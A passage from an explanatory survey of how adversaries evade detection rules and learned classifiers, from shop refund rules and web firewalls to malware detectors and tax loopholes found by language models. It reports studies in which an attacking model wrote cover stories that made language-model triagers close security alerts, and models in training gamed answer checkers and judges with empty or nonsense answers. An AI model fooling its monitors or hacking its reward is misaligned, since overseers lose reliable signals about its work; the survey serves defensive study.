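3. Plans that broke a rule got no reward. The others earned more the better they ranked in the group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
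4. Training made the better-rewarded kinds of plan more likely.
5. The system turned each successful loophole into a new rule against it, which applied from the next round.

The researchers then counted how many of the known loopholes the model found and compared training with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not change the model.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
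|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Many plans at once, no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training worked best on the historical rules, but the untrained model already found 54% of the loopholes in them when it wrote many plans. On the fictional rules, sampling many plans without training worked better than training. The model evidently had most of its ability to find loopholes before training.

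Some of that ability is probably recall. The historical loopholes had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents, which may have been in the model's training data. In a case about airline fares, one plan matched nine of the ten known amendments and used the established name "hidden city" for the trick of booking a connecting flight and getting off at the connection. In a case about drug patents, the model first found loopholes that US law had closed in 2003 and 2013, then some that pending bills would close. Those bills are also public, so finding the later loopholes may not show foresight.

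Recall can't explain all of the model's results, because it had no news reports to draw on for the fictional worlds, although the planted loopholes followed familiar types. Training on historical rules also carried over to the invented rules, where the best version trained that way beat direct training by more than 15 percentage points. Choosing the best version afterwards somewhat inflates that gap, but the result still suggests a general skill.

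Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a plan matched a known loophole. People checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93, which supports the rediscovery figures, though the model was sometimes too lenient. About 13% of the distinct strategies for historical rules matched no known amendment. These might be new loopholes, but no legal expert confirmed that they would work, and the study of tax strategies shows how unreliable models can be at judging this.

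Even when the penalties in the scoring were 20 times the normal level, the model still found most of the historical loopholes, though it took longer to find its first. In the simulation, however, a failed plan only reduced the model's reward, and it could always try again, whereas a real evader may lose an account, a licence or their freedom.

### What stronger models might change

All four studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably understate what current models can find. Reading the law accurately is still difficult for models, though. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions on US law, along with tools for searching cases and the web. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% completely correctly. But the benchmark tested ordinary legal research, and an evader can tolerate a much higher error rate than a law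 firm can, because one good idea in a hundred is enough if the bad ones are easy to recognize.

Evaders can check cheaply whether an attempt works when a till or a firewall responds at once. In tax, the definitive answer may come from a court years later, and until then somebody has to pay an expert for an opinion. Better models will therefore probably help evaders soonest where the rule system itself shows whether they have succeeded.

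### Limits on trials, delayed answers and records of probing

A defender can make those answers harder to get. Six of the ten trials in the search for the shop's limit triggered a flag. If the shop bars a customer after one flag, a lone customer has to start low and go up by 1 each time, because a larger step might trigger a flag without revealing the exact limit. Friends can help, since each one lets the group trigger one more flag.

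| People taking part | Trials needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit on flags | 10 |

With two people, the first goes up by 45, then 44, then 43, and so on until flagged. The second then searches the last step one unit at a time. In general, n trials and k flags can distinguish 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k) values, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The limit works well only if the shop can stop people from returning under another name.

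The same applies to a cap on the number of trials. At 100 messages a day, the median searches in Lowd and Meek's experiment would take between 90 days and about seven years. With 100 accounts, they would take between one day and a month. Lowd and Meek suggest running trials in parallel.

Delaying answers slows a search in which each trial depends on the one before. If the shop answered only at the end of each day, the ten-trial search would take ten days. The customer could find the limit in two days by submitting 31 amounts a day, or in three days by submitting 9 a day. These searches would take 62 and 27 trials instead of ten, which would make them easier to notice. A delay also inconveniences every honest customer waiting for a refund.

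A system's owner can use records of attempts to detect probing while it is under way. For example, honest customers rarely ring up and cancel refunds of 501, 251, 126 and 63 in a row. The records also show which condition someone is testing. To see the pattern, the owner has to keep cancelled and unflagged attempts as well as flagged ones, and link related attempts.

The effectiveness of such measures against determined adversaries is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Lowd and Meek did not determine what an adversary could learn from observation alone when trials require too many resources, or whether knowledge of the current filter would still help after the defender changed it.

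None of these measures affects someone who can search for gaps without contacting the defender. Anyone can download the Sigma rules or the Core Rule Set and test unlimited variants on their own computer, with every score visible. Similarly, if someone uses a language model to look for gaps in a published tax code, the tax authority receives nothing until a taxpayer files a return.

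## How evading rules differs from evading learned classifiers

Lowd and Meek's search works on a points system whether people chose the weights or an algorithm learned them from data, because the formal problem is the same. The system gives each case x a score f(x) and flags the case if the score is at least t. The gap is all target conduct that scores below t, and the adversary looks for the easiest way into it. A single hand-written rule also fits this description, with f(x) equal to 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, and t equal to 1.

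In practice, the two kinds of system have different gaps and reveal different things to an adversary.

| | Hand-written rules | Learned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of gaps | Cases the author forgot or described too narrowly | Cases unlike the training data, and accidental patterns in that data |
| Use of gradients | None for yes-or-no conditions | Direct if the score is smooth, otherwise through a stand-in model |
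| Visibility of the boundary | Anyone who has the text can read it | Even the owner may have to find it by testing |
| Carrying over to other systems | Complete where the same rule runs, otherwise uncertain | Often partial, since similar data produce similar boundaries |
| Signs of an evasion | Usually none | Sometimes an unusual score |
| Repair | Edit a condition | Collect examples and retrain |

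Many real systems combine hand-written rules with learned classifiers. For example, a classifier can take the results of rules as input, or a rule can test a classifier's score.

### Where the gaps come from

Someone who finds a gap in a rule can usually explain it in one sentence, such as "the till has no rule for the word 'handset'". Gaps in a learned classifier are harder to explain because they come from the examples it was trained on. If most of the fraudulent refunds in the shop's records happened on Saturdays, the classifier may treat a refund on a Tuesday as less suspicious. Nobody chose this gap and the owner may never notice it, but it makes fraud on a Tuesday less likely to be caught.

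In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found an accident of this kind in MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. MalConv separated malicious from harmless Windows programs almost perfectly, but it had partly learned to recognize the software tools used to make the harmless ones. It flagged only 0.09% of harmless programs made with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those made with unfamiliar ones. A threshold high enough to limit false alarms on programs made with unfamiliar tools to 1% would have missed all the malware. A second model that used facts about each file's structure still caught about 99%.

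Rules and learned components can also fail on the same new attacks. Canale compared eleven detection pipelines on a simulated company network with 26 types of attack, ten of which Canale wrote only after tuning the rules. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of the older types but 22% of those of the new types. Another pipeline combined the same rules with learned profiles of normal behaviour and spread suspicion between linked accounts and devices. Its detection rate fell from 97% to 30%, so both pipelines lost more than two thirds of their detection rate. Because both used the tuned rules, the comparison does not fully separate the effects of rules and learning. The new attacks were also unfamiliar to both pipelines, but nobody had adapted them to evade either one.

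### From spam filters to gradient attacks

According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, researchers improvised attacks on learned spam filters and malware detectors between 2004 and 2006. Others soon worked out systematic attacks on linear classifiers, which add up weighted properties. By 2010 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

That hope weakened once attackers could follow gradients. A gradient lists how much the score changes for a small change in each property, so it shows the most efficient direction to move. Suppose the shop's classifier scores a refund as 3u + 4v, where u and v are two measurements of the refund, and flags scores above 20. The gradient is (3, 4). A refund that scores 30 has to lose 10 points to avoid being flagged. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by straight-line distance, reduces u by 1.2 and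 v by 1.6, in proportion to the gradient, and has a distance of 2. Reducing v alone would take a distance of 2.5, and reducing u alone would take 3.33.

In a nonlinear classifier the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (first presented in 2013, put online in 2017) showed that this works on both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Earlier methods had covered only linear classifiers and a limited class of nonlinear ones.

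Gradients don't help an adversary evade the shop's hand-written rule. The rule gives the same result for refunds of 180 and 179, so a small change doesn't show whether to raise or lower the amount. An adversary who has the rule's text doesn't need a gradient anyway, because the text includes the threshold of 100.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFRATE, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFRATE measured 202 properties of the file, and 1,000 decision trees voted on the result. By adding filler text to a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFRATE examined, the researchers could set 35 of the properties freely and increase another 33. The filler worked because the two programs read the same file differently, a problem that also affects hand-written rules. People had written the patterns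 that PDFRATE used to measure the properties, and only the trees were learned from data.

One of the two attacks, mimicry, changed as many properties as possible to match those of a harmless file. The other used gradients. Decision trees have no gradients because they are series of yes-or-no tests, so the researchers trained a smooth stand-in classifier on similar files and followed its gradient instead. Following the gradient sometimes required impossible values, such as a negative file size, and the researchers then used the closest values they could achieve.

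PDFRATE originally scored the 100 malicious test files at almost 100%. An attacker who knew only some of the properties it used could lower the median score to about 33%. Also knowing the type of classifier and having its training data lowered the median only a little further, to about 28%. PDFRATE's designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. This worked when the real attack matched the expected one exactly, but detection fell below 10% against a different attack.

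Learned classifiers still have no general defence against evasion. In 2018, Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that nobody had an effective way to protect deep neural networks, and adversarial images remain an open problem. Some classifiers are fairly hard to evade, though. Canale found that published tricks for disguising malware got at most 1% of files past the classifier MalConv. An attacker who knew the whole model and followed its gradient got 16.8% past it by adding 10 kilobytes to each file.

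Language models can be easier to fool, and the attacker doesn't need a gradient. Canale had models read security alerts and close the ones that looked harmless. An attacking model wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, and its only feedback before trying again was whether the alert was closed. Excluding alerts that were closed even without such text, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. The stronger Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% within four. The successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as authorized maintenance, rather than commands to the model.

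Canale directed these deliberate attacks at the malware classifier and the language models, not at the rules. The pipeline comparison therefore doesn't show whether rules or learned components better resist an adversary who adapts.

### The same firewall rules with expert and learned weights

Two studies of Core Rule Set come closer to a direct comparison because they keep the rules and change only the weights. Experts assigned each rule 2 to 5 points, and a request's score is the sum of the points for the rules it matches. A linear classifier also adds up weights for the matching rules, but it learns them from examples of attacks and legitimate requests, and they can be zero or negative.

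*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compared expert and learned weights for the rules against SQL injection, without an adversary. Each system's threshold was set so that it blocked 1% of legitimate requests. With the smallest rule set, both systems caught 92.5% of attacks. With all the rules active, learned weights caught about 99% and expert weights only 68.6%. Some of the extra rules often match legitimate requests. A learned model can ignore those rules, but with expert weights the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, so more attacks fall below it.

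*ModSec-AdvLearn*, by Floris, Scano and colleagues, added an adversary. It used 62 rules and two datasets, one with legitimate queries generated by a program and the other with legitimate requests from real traffic. An automated tool rewrote each attack in the test without changing what it did, for example by changing its spacing or number format. The tool used the firewall's score to guide its search and could query the firewall up to 2,000 times per attack.

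The researchers also trained versions of the classifier on rewritten attacks. They replaced 5,000 attacks in each training set, which was half of the attacks in the first set and a quarter of those in the second. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1% with all the rules active.

| Weights | First dataset, original attacks | First dataset, rewritten | Second dataset, original attacks | Second dataset, rewritten |
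|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Learned | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned, with a cap on each weight | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Learned, trained on rewritten attacks | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Learned, with both | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

On the first dataset, rewriting the attacks lowered detection by 22 percentage points with the expert weights and 23 with the ordinary learned weights. The learned weights did better under attack only because they had started higher. On the second dataset, they lost 30 points, while the expert weights lost 45. Training on rewritten attacks reduced the learned weights' losses to 3 and 6 points on the two datasets and barely affected detection of ordinary attacks.

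The comparison somewhat understates how well expert weights perform, since using all the rules is not their best configuration. With the smallest rule set, which is the default, expert weights caught 92.8% of the original attacks in the second dataset and 59.5% of the rewritten ones. (Floris and colleagues report about 58% for the full rule set under attack in their text, but their results table has the 30.9% shown here.) The headline claim that the new method is 85% more robust is a relative figure, comparing 84.9% for a nonlinear model trained on attacks with 45.9% for the best expert configuration on the first dataset.

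### Why capping the weights can help

Suppose a firewall blocks any request that scores 5 points or more, and an attack matches four rules with weights of 6, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 9, but an adversary who evades the first rule lowers it to 3. If no weight may exceed 3, the classifier has to spread the points, for example as 3, 2, 2 and 2. The total is still 9, but evading any one rule leaves at least 6, so the firewall still blocks the request.

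More generally, if every weight lies between −c and c, changing the results of k rules can lower the score by at most k × c. This limit also covers rules with negative weights, which an adversary would want to trigger. A cap forces the adversary to get round more rules, though each rule is as easy to get round as before. Training minimizes the classifier's errors while keeping every weight within the cap.

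On the second dataset, the classifier with capped weights caught 98.3% of rewritten attacks without having seen one in training. On the first dataset, the capped weights did worse than ordinary learned weights. One likely reason is that a single rewriting can disable several rules at once, so the adversary may not need many separate changes. With a smaller rule set on the first dataset, the capped weights did better, catching 76.7% of rewritten attacks compared with 59.9% for ordinary learned weights.

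Training on rewritten attacks accounts for which rules fail together. Floris and colleagues found that after ordinary training, most of the positive weights were on rules that the rewriting tool could defeat. After training on rewritten attacks, the classifier relied more on rules that the tool did not affect, and on some that matched only because of traces the tool left behind.

The large improvement may not carry over to other adversaries. The training and test attacks came from the same tool, although the researchers ran it separately against each classifier. Another tool, or a careful person, might not leave the same traces. PDFRATE's defence failed in this way when the attack changed.

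The experiment also gave the adversary the same access to every system, so its results don't measure the advantage of secret weights. The expert weights are public, but a company that learns its own weights can keep them secret. An outsider would then have to send suspicious requests to the live firewall or train a substitute model.

### Catching near misses of detection rules

After finding many gaps in public detection rules, Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, a detector that keeps the rules and adds a classifier alongside them. Collecting examples of attacks is difficult, so AMIDES uses the rules themselves as examples of malicious activity.

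1. It takes the pieces of text that the rules search for in command lines, leaving out those that belong to exceptions.
2. It takes command lines from the organization's normal activity.
3. It breaks both into words and gives rare words more weight.
4. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

The classifier then raises an alert for any new command that matches no rule but looks more like the rules than like normal activity. Further classifiers, one per rule, estimate which rule the command evaded, and the analyst gets the ten most likely rules. Because an alert from either the rules or the classifier is enough, adding the classifier cannot make evasion easier.

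The researchers' four weeks of data on normal activity came from a network with more than 50,000 users. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the last two, together with their 512 evasions. It detected 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million normal events. For 95% of the evasions it detected, the evaded rule was on the list of ten.

The absence of false alarms is impressive, but the network may have made them easy to avoid. The data came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related programs, with only 266 different program names among 155 million events. Developers' computers would be much less uniform. The default setting also happened to catch the most evasions possible without a false alarm on the test data. A more sensitive setting would have caught 75% of evasions, but about nine in ten alerts would have been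 false.

Uetz and colleagues tested AMIDES on evasions written to get past the rules, not the classifier, so the 70% is an estimate for attackers who don't know that AMIDES is there. They acknowledge that an attacker could add words that are common in normal commands, a form of mimicry, and leave this to future work. They expect it to be difficult because a real attacker gets only one try. That is reasonable if the attacker can't practise, but the rules and the code for AMIDES are public, so an attacker could build a stand-in with guesses about normal activity, much as in the PDFRATE study.

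### Answer checkers in AI training

Language models can also evade rules and learned judges during training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, for instance, a checker compares each of the model's answers with a known solution, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepts. A wrong answer that the checker accepts is therefore an evasion, although nobody intends it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that the model doesn't need to see the checker's code, because the reward is enough to guide it.

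*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-written checkers with language models that act as judges. More than 99% of the answers the hand-written checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, usually because of an unexpected format. To recover these, the researchers had a language model judge the answers that the checkers rejected.

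Such a combination rejects an answer only if both the rules and the judge reject it. An attacker therefore needs to evade only the easier of the two, and strict rules don't help if the judge is easy to fool.

| Checker used in training | Best average score on maths tests | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules plus an ordinary language model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules plus the same model after training as a judge | 55.6% | Yes |

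Training the judge had made it more accurate on ordinary answers. But after about 450 rounds, the model being trained on the judge's rewards began giving answers that were a single symbol or a long stretch of nonsense, and the judge accepted them. The rewards rose sharply while the real quality of the answers fell. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on answers from a model trained to earn its rewards.

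When the researchers tried such tricks directly on the ordinary language model, single symbols and similar empty answers also fooled it, 23.6% of the time. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find these tricks. Another kind of judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was fooled by the main kinds of trick in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the model being trained did not exploit it.

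Hand-written checkers can also be exploited if they test only a rough sign of success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one study, models had to find a logical rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only whether each example got the right label. Models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Another checker accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

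Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker makes errors matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to cause them. In one experiment, the checker gave the wrong verdict on a random 40% of questions, and the trained model scored 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without these errors. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A gap in a hand-written rule is usually like the second case, because the same trick works every time.

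Developers can't always avoid language-model judges by writing stricter rules. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong judge matters most when answers are difficult to verify, such as long formulas with many equivalent forms. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stronger judge reduced exploitation in medical and scientific questions but still gave some credit that a panel of other models rejected.

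### After a successful evasion

An evasion of a public detection rule works at every organization that uses the rule unchanged, but it may fail against a rule with slightly different wording. An evasion of a learned classifier is less certain to work on another classifier, but it works across a wider range of them. The PDFRATE attackers did nearly as well with a substitute classifier trained on other files as with the original training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind may therefore make evasion only slightly harder.

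A successful evasion raises no alert, so the defender often doesn't learn of it, whether the system uses rules or a learned classifier. A score can show that a case came close to the threshold, while a yes-or-no rule treats a near miss like any other harmless case. AMIDES recovers some of the information about near misses that such rules discard. In AI training, developers can regularly have a more reliable judge mark a sample of answers. A growing gap between its marks and the rewards may mean that the model is exploiting the reward system. Huang and colleagues detected the exploitation in their experiment this way.

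Rules are usually quicker to repair than learned classifiers. Someone who learns about the word "handset" can add it the same day and see from the new wording which other refunds it will affect. A small edit can still have large effects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a written policy as an exact checker and found that an outdated copy with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible cases. Because the policy was written down, the researchers could check every case and find the affected ones.

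Retraining a classifier can be quick. AMIDES took 42 minutes to train on two weeks of data. It is harder to find examples of the new evasion and to make sure the repair covers more than those examples. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. Average wrong acceptances during later training runs fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that worked on the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Sometimes an extra check is enough. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to overwhelm a language-model judge with increasingly complex code until the researchers added a separate check of the agent's output style.

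Retraining also lets adversaries attack a classifier through its training data. Bursztein reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking many spam messages as legitimate. If the filter had learned from those reports without safeguards, the spammers could have changed what it classified as spam instead of looking for ways to evade it. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and testing each new version of a classifier on a fixed set of known cases before release.

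## Maintaining rules as exceptions accumulate

The maintainer of a hand-written rule can stop a false alarm on the day it appears, usually by adding an exception. Each exception may be sensible, but none makes the rule harder to evade, and removing them later is seldom anyone's job. The harm they do over the years depends on how often people add them, how long they last and who can qualify for them.

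### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate rule raises mostly false alarms when the target conduct is rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates this with a medical test, and the same numbers work for computer events. Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a rule flags 99% of attacks and 1% of everything else. In a million events:

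- 100 are attacks, and the rule flags 99 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the rule flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or 0.98%. In general, let p be the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks the rule flags, and f the share of harmless events it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

With p fixed at 1 in 10,000, different rules give these results:

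| Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.98% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 49.8% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 41.2% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks barely improves the quality of the alerts, but flagging fewer harmless events improves it greatly, even if the rule then misses 30% of attacks, as in the bottom row. A maintainer who wants colleagues to take alerts seriously therefore has a strong reason to narrow the rule.

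In Axelsson's own, harsher scenario for computer security, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alerts were to be real. Axelsson also cites studies of operators who monitor alarms in power stations, in paper mills and on ships, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

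### Why maintainers add exceptions

The measured share of useful alerts can be much lower than Axelsson's 1%. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analyzed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were related to successful attacks. At least another 27% came from failed attacks. The centre runs an unusually open network, so other organizations may see a different mix.

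The largest group, 49%, were "benign triggers", where the rule matches exactly what its author described but the organization has a good reason for the activity. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organization keeps because some older software needs it. Security staff surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

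Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why adding an exception is usually the rational response to false alerts. The maintainer seldom has the authority to remove the harmless program that causes them. A more precise rule takes time to write, and may be impossible if the log record contains nothing that distinguishes the harmless case from an attack. Deleting the rule would remove all of its coverage, whereas an exception for one program takes a minute to add and leaves the rest of the rule in place.

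The benefit of an exception is also much easier to see than the harm it does. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage network detection rules. These professionals judged a rule mainly by how many alerts and false alarms it produced, and had hardly any feedback about attacks their rules missed. At the supercomputing centre, the network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the period. The researchers could count those four only because the centre had investigated them by other means.

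### How often public rules change

Long and Evans traced the public history of 6,859 rules, over up to nine years, in the Sigma project and a similar collection from the software company Splunk. The logic of about 56% of the rules changed at least once, and the median revised rule changed twice. The researchers used a language model to classify each revision, based on its text, as meant either to catch more attacks or to reduce false alarms. By this classification, 30% of the revised Sigma rules and 26% of the revised Splunk rules alternated between the two.

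False alarms seem to prompt quick repairs. When a Sigma maintainer narrowed a rule after widening it, the median gap between the two changes was 44 days, compared with 125 days between one widening and the next.

Some rules change back and forth because their maintainers never settle a design choice. One Splunk rule is meant to detect someone creating a user account and making it an administrator. Over several years, the maintainers switched repeatedly between a version that alerts on either event and one that requires both. Long and Evans suggest splitting such a rule in two and sending the alerts to separate queues, so that those from the broad version don't overwhelm the people who handle urgent cases.

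They also looked for exact reversals, where one revision changes a rule's structure and the next restores it. Reversals occurred in only 9.2% of the revised Sigma rules. The median time to restoration was 114.5 hours in Sigma and 159.6 hours in the Splunk collection. These medians cover only changes that were undone, so they don't show that maintainers generally notice and undo mistakes quickly.

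Suppose a shop owner adds 100 exceptions to a refund rule, withdraws three of them after 2, 5 and 9 days, and keeps the other 97 for good. The median time to withdrawal of those three is 5 days, and it would be the same if the owner had never added the other 97. To learn how long exceptions last, a researcher has to track every exception from the day it is added, whether or not anyone ever removes it.

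### Identifying a narrowing

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did this for the Sigma rules, using the 8,234 logic revisions that Long and Evans had collected. Maintainers don't label a revision as a narrowing, so the researchers inferred it from three counts before and after each revision: the conditions inside exceptions, the values listed in those conditions, and the conditions outside exceptions that restrict what the rule matches. A revision counts as a narrowing if

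- the number of exception conditions rises, or stays the same while they list more values, and
- the number of conditions outside exceptions does not rise.

A withdrawal is the reverse, with fewer exception conditions or values and no growth outside them. The shop's rule, with its exception for loyalty members, illustrates this.

| The owner's revision | Exception conditions | Values listed | Conditions outside | Result |
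|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also exempts the airport branch | +1 | +1 | 0 | Narrowing |
| Adds "staff" to the exempt customer types | 0 | +1 | 0 | Narrowing |
| Starts flagging refunds as store credit, except for prize winners | +1 | +1 | +1 | Not a narrowing |
| Replaces "loyalty member" and "staff" with "any registered customer" | 0 | −1 | 0 | Withdrawal (wrongly) |

The second row is easy to miss because adding a value to an existing list leaves the rule's structure unchanged, so comparing structures does not detect the narrowing. Such additions made up 31% of the narrowings in Sigma. The last row is a known weakness because replacing two specific exceptions with one broad exception can let more cases through while lowering the counts.

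To validate the test, one of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The researcher could not label 27 of them from the text. Of the revisions that the test had marked as narrowings, the researcher could label 58 and agreed with the test on 48 (83%).

The researchers also estimate that the test finds 91% of all narrowings, but this figure depends heavily on 13 decided revisions representing 5,861 in which the test detected no change to the exceptions. None of the 13 was a narrowing. If one had been, the estimate would have fallen to about 70%.

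The maintainers' notes give some independent support for this. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 31% of the notes on narrowings that the researchers could match to a single change, but in 3% of the notes on revisions that neither added nor withdrew exceptions.

### How exceptions accumulate and persist

In the test, 1,642 revisions added exceptions and 304 withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of added exceptions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth is not just a result of the collection getting larger. Maintainers also kept adding exceptions long after a rule was new. The median rule was 492 days old when they added one.

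Measuring how long exceptions last is difficult because most are still in place and some are recent. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exception for the time it was observed. Suppose the shop has four exceptions. The owner withdraws one a year after adding it, when all four are under observation, so three quarters survive. Another was added only 18 months ago, so it drops out of the count at that age. The owner withdraws a third two years after adding it, when only two remain under observation, so half of those survive. The estimated share that lasts beyond two years is 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5%.

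An estimated 96.6% of the Sigma exceptions were still in place after one month, 89.9% after one year and 86.7% after three years. About three quarters of the removals happened within the first year, and almost none happened after two years.

The 86.7% figure could be too high or too low, although the paper describes it as a lower bound. The paper treats an exception as removed once the rule's counts fall back to where they were before the exception was added. If the shop's owner exempts loyalty members, then exempts staff, and later withdraws only the first exception, the counts never fall that far and the removal is missed. Withdrawing a different exception can also bring the counts down, so that an exception still in place is recorded as removed. There were so few withdrawals overall that most exceptions must have lasted either way, but the exact percentage is less certain than the paper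 implies.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers take more care with a rule when it is the only one covering a particular attack technique. They matched rules to techniques using the rules' labels, and found that 63 of 71 exceptions to such rules were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 exceptions to rules whose technique was also covered by another rule (p = 0.49). They conclude that maintainers don't weigh exceptions by their consequences. That may be true, but only eight exceptions in the first group had been removed, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the labels are sometimes wrong.

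The study offers a plausible explanation for why exceptions persist. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exception suppresses the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider it. Removals were concentrated in the first year, which fits this explanation, although the study did not test it.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows component for making backup copies, which ransomware also tampers with before it encrypts a victim's files. Maintainers added 27 exceptions to the rule over the years. Of these, 24 are still in force, and maintainers only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 they exempted everything in the two standard folders for installed programs and asked users, in a note, to replace this exception with the exact applications they run. The broad exception was still in the rule three and a half years later.

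These findings all come from one public repository. The researchers did not observe any organization using the rules, and some organizations may remove exceptions they don't need or add many more of their own. The researchers did not observe attackers either, so the study cannot show whether anyone has used the exploitable exceptions.

### Which exceptions to review first

Most teams can't realistically review thousands of exceptions one by one, so they need to prioritize. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose two criteria that a maintainer can read from the rule itself: how easily an adversary can qualify for the exception, and how much it covers. They found that any program that can choose a filename could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file's path. But many of those exempt a single named file, while some exceptions that are harder to qualify for exempt a whole folder. Sorting the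 5,336 path values by both criteria gives the following results.

| | One specific file | A folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Any program can qualify | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Needs permission to write in a protected place | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fit none of the four groups. A review should start with the 657 values (12.3%) that are both easy to satisfy and broad. The 18.4% that are hard to satisfy and narrow are usually sound and can wait. At ten minutes per value, checking the 657 would take about 110 hours, and checking the whole set would take about 890.

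A review can narrow an exception instead of removing it. In one Sigma revision, a maintainer took five exceptions based on bare filenames, rewrote three to require the full path, and dropped the other two. The harmless programs stayed exempt, but files with the same names in other locations did not.

The two criteria can't show whether an exception is justified. An organization that runs the exempt software on every computer may be right to make a broad exception, and even a narrow exception may be a mistake.

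### Keeping a record of each exception

A reviewer who doesn't know why an exception exists will hesitate to remove it. Recording the reason when somebody adds it costs little. The shop's entry for its loyalty exception might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Members' purchases are usually on file, so their refunds caused false alarms |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Review date | Six months after the exception starts |
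| Who can qualify | Anyone who signs up at the counter |
| What it covers | All phones at any price |
| Other rules for the same conduct | None |

The last three lines would probably have led the owner to exempt only members with that phone on their account. On the review date, the named owner has to decide whether to keep the exception. Automatic expiry would be stricter, but if the reason for the exception still held, the false alarms would all come back at once.

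The shop can also recover some of the evidence that an exception hides. The till could count members' refunds that it would have flagged for non-members, without calling the manager. If the count stays at zero, probably nobody needs the exception any more. If it rises suddenly, people may have found the gap, particularly if many of them joined the scheme the same day.

Most of the material on maintaining rules as exceptions accumulate is advice. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend setting review dates, checking how broad each proposed exception is and how easy it is to qualify for, and issuing a warning if no other rule covers the same technique. They measured the accumulation of exceptions but did not test whether these steps reduce it. A trial would have to count missed attacks as well as exceptions removed, since a team could easily shorten its list by deleting harmless exceptions.

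### Neglected rules and outdated copies

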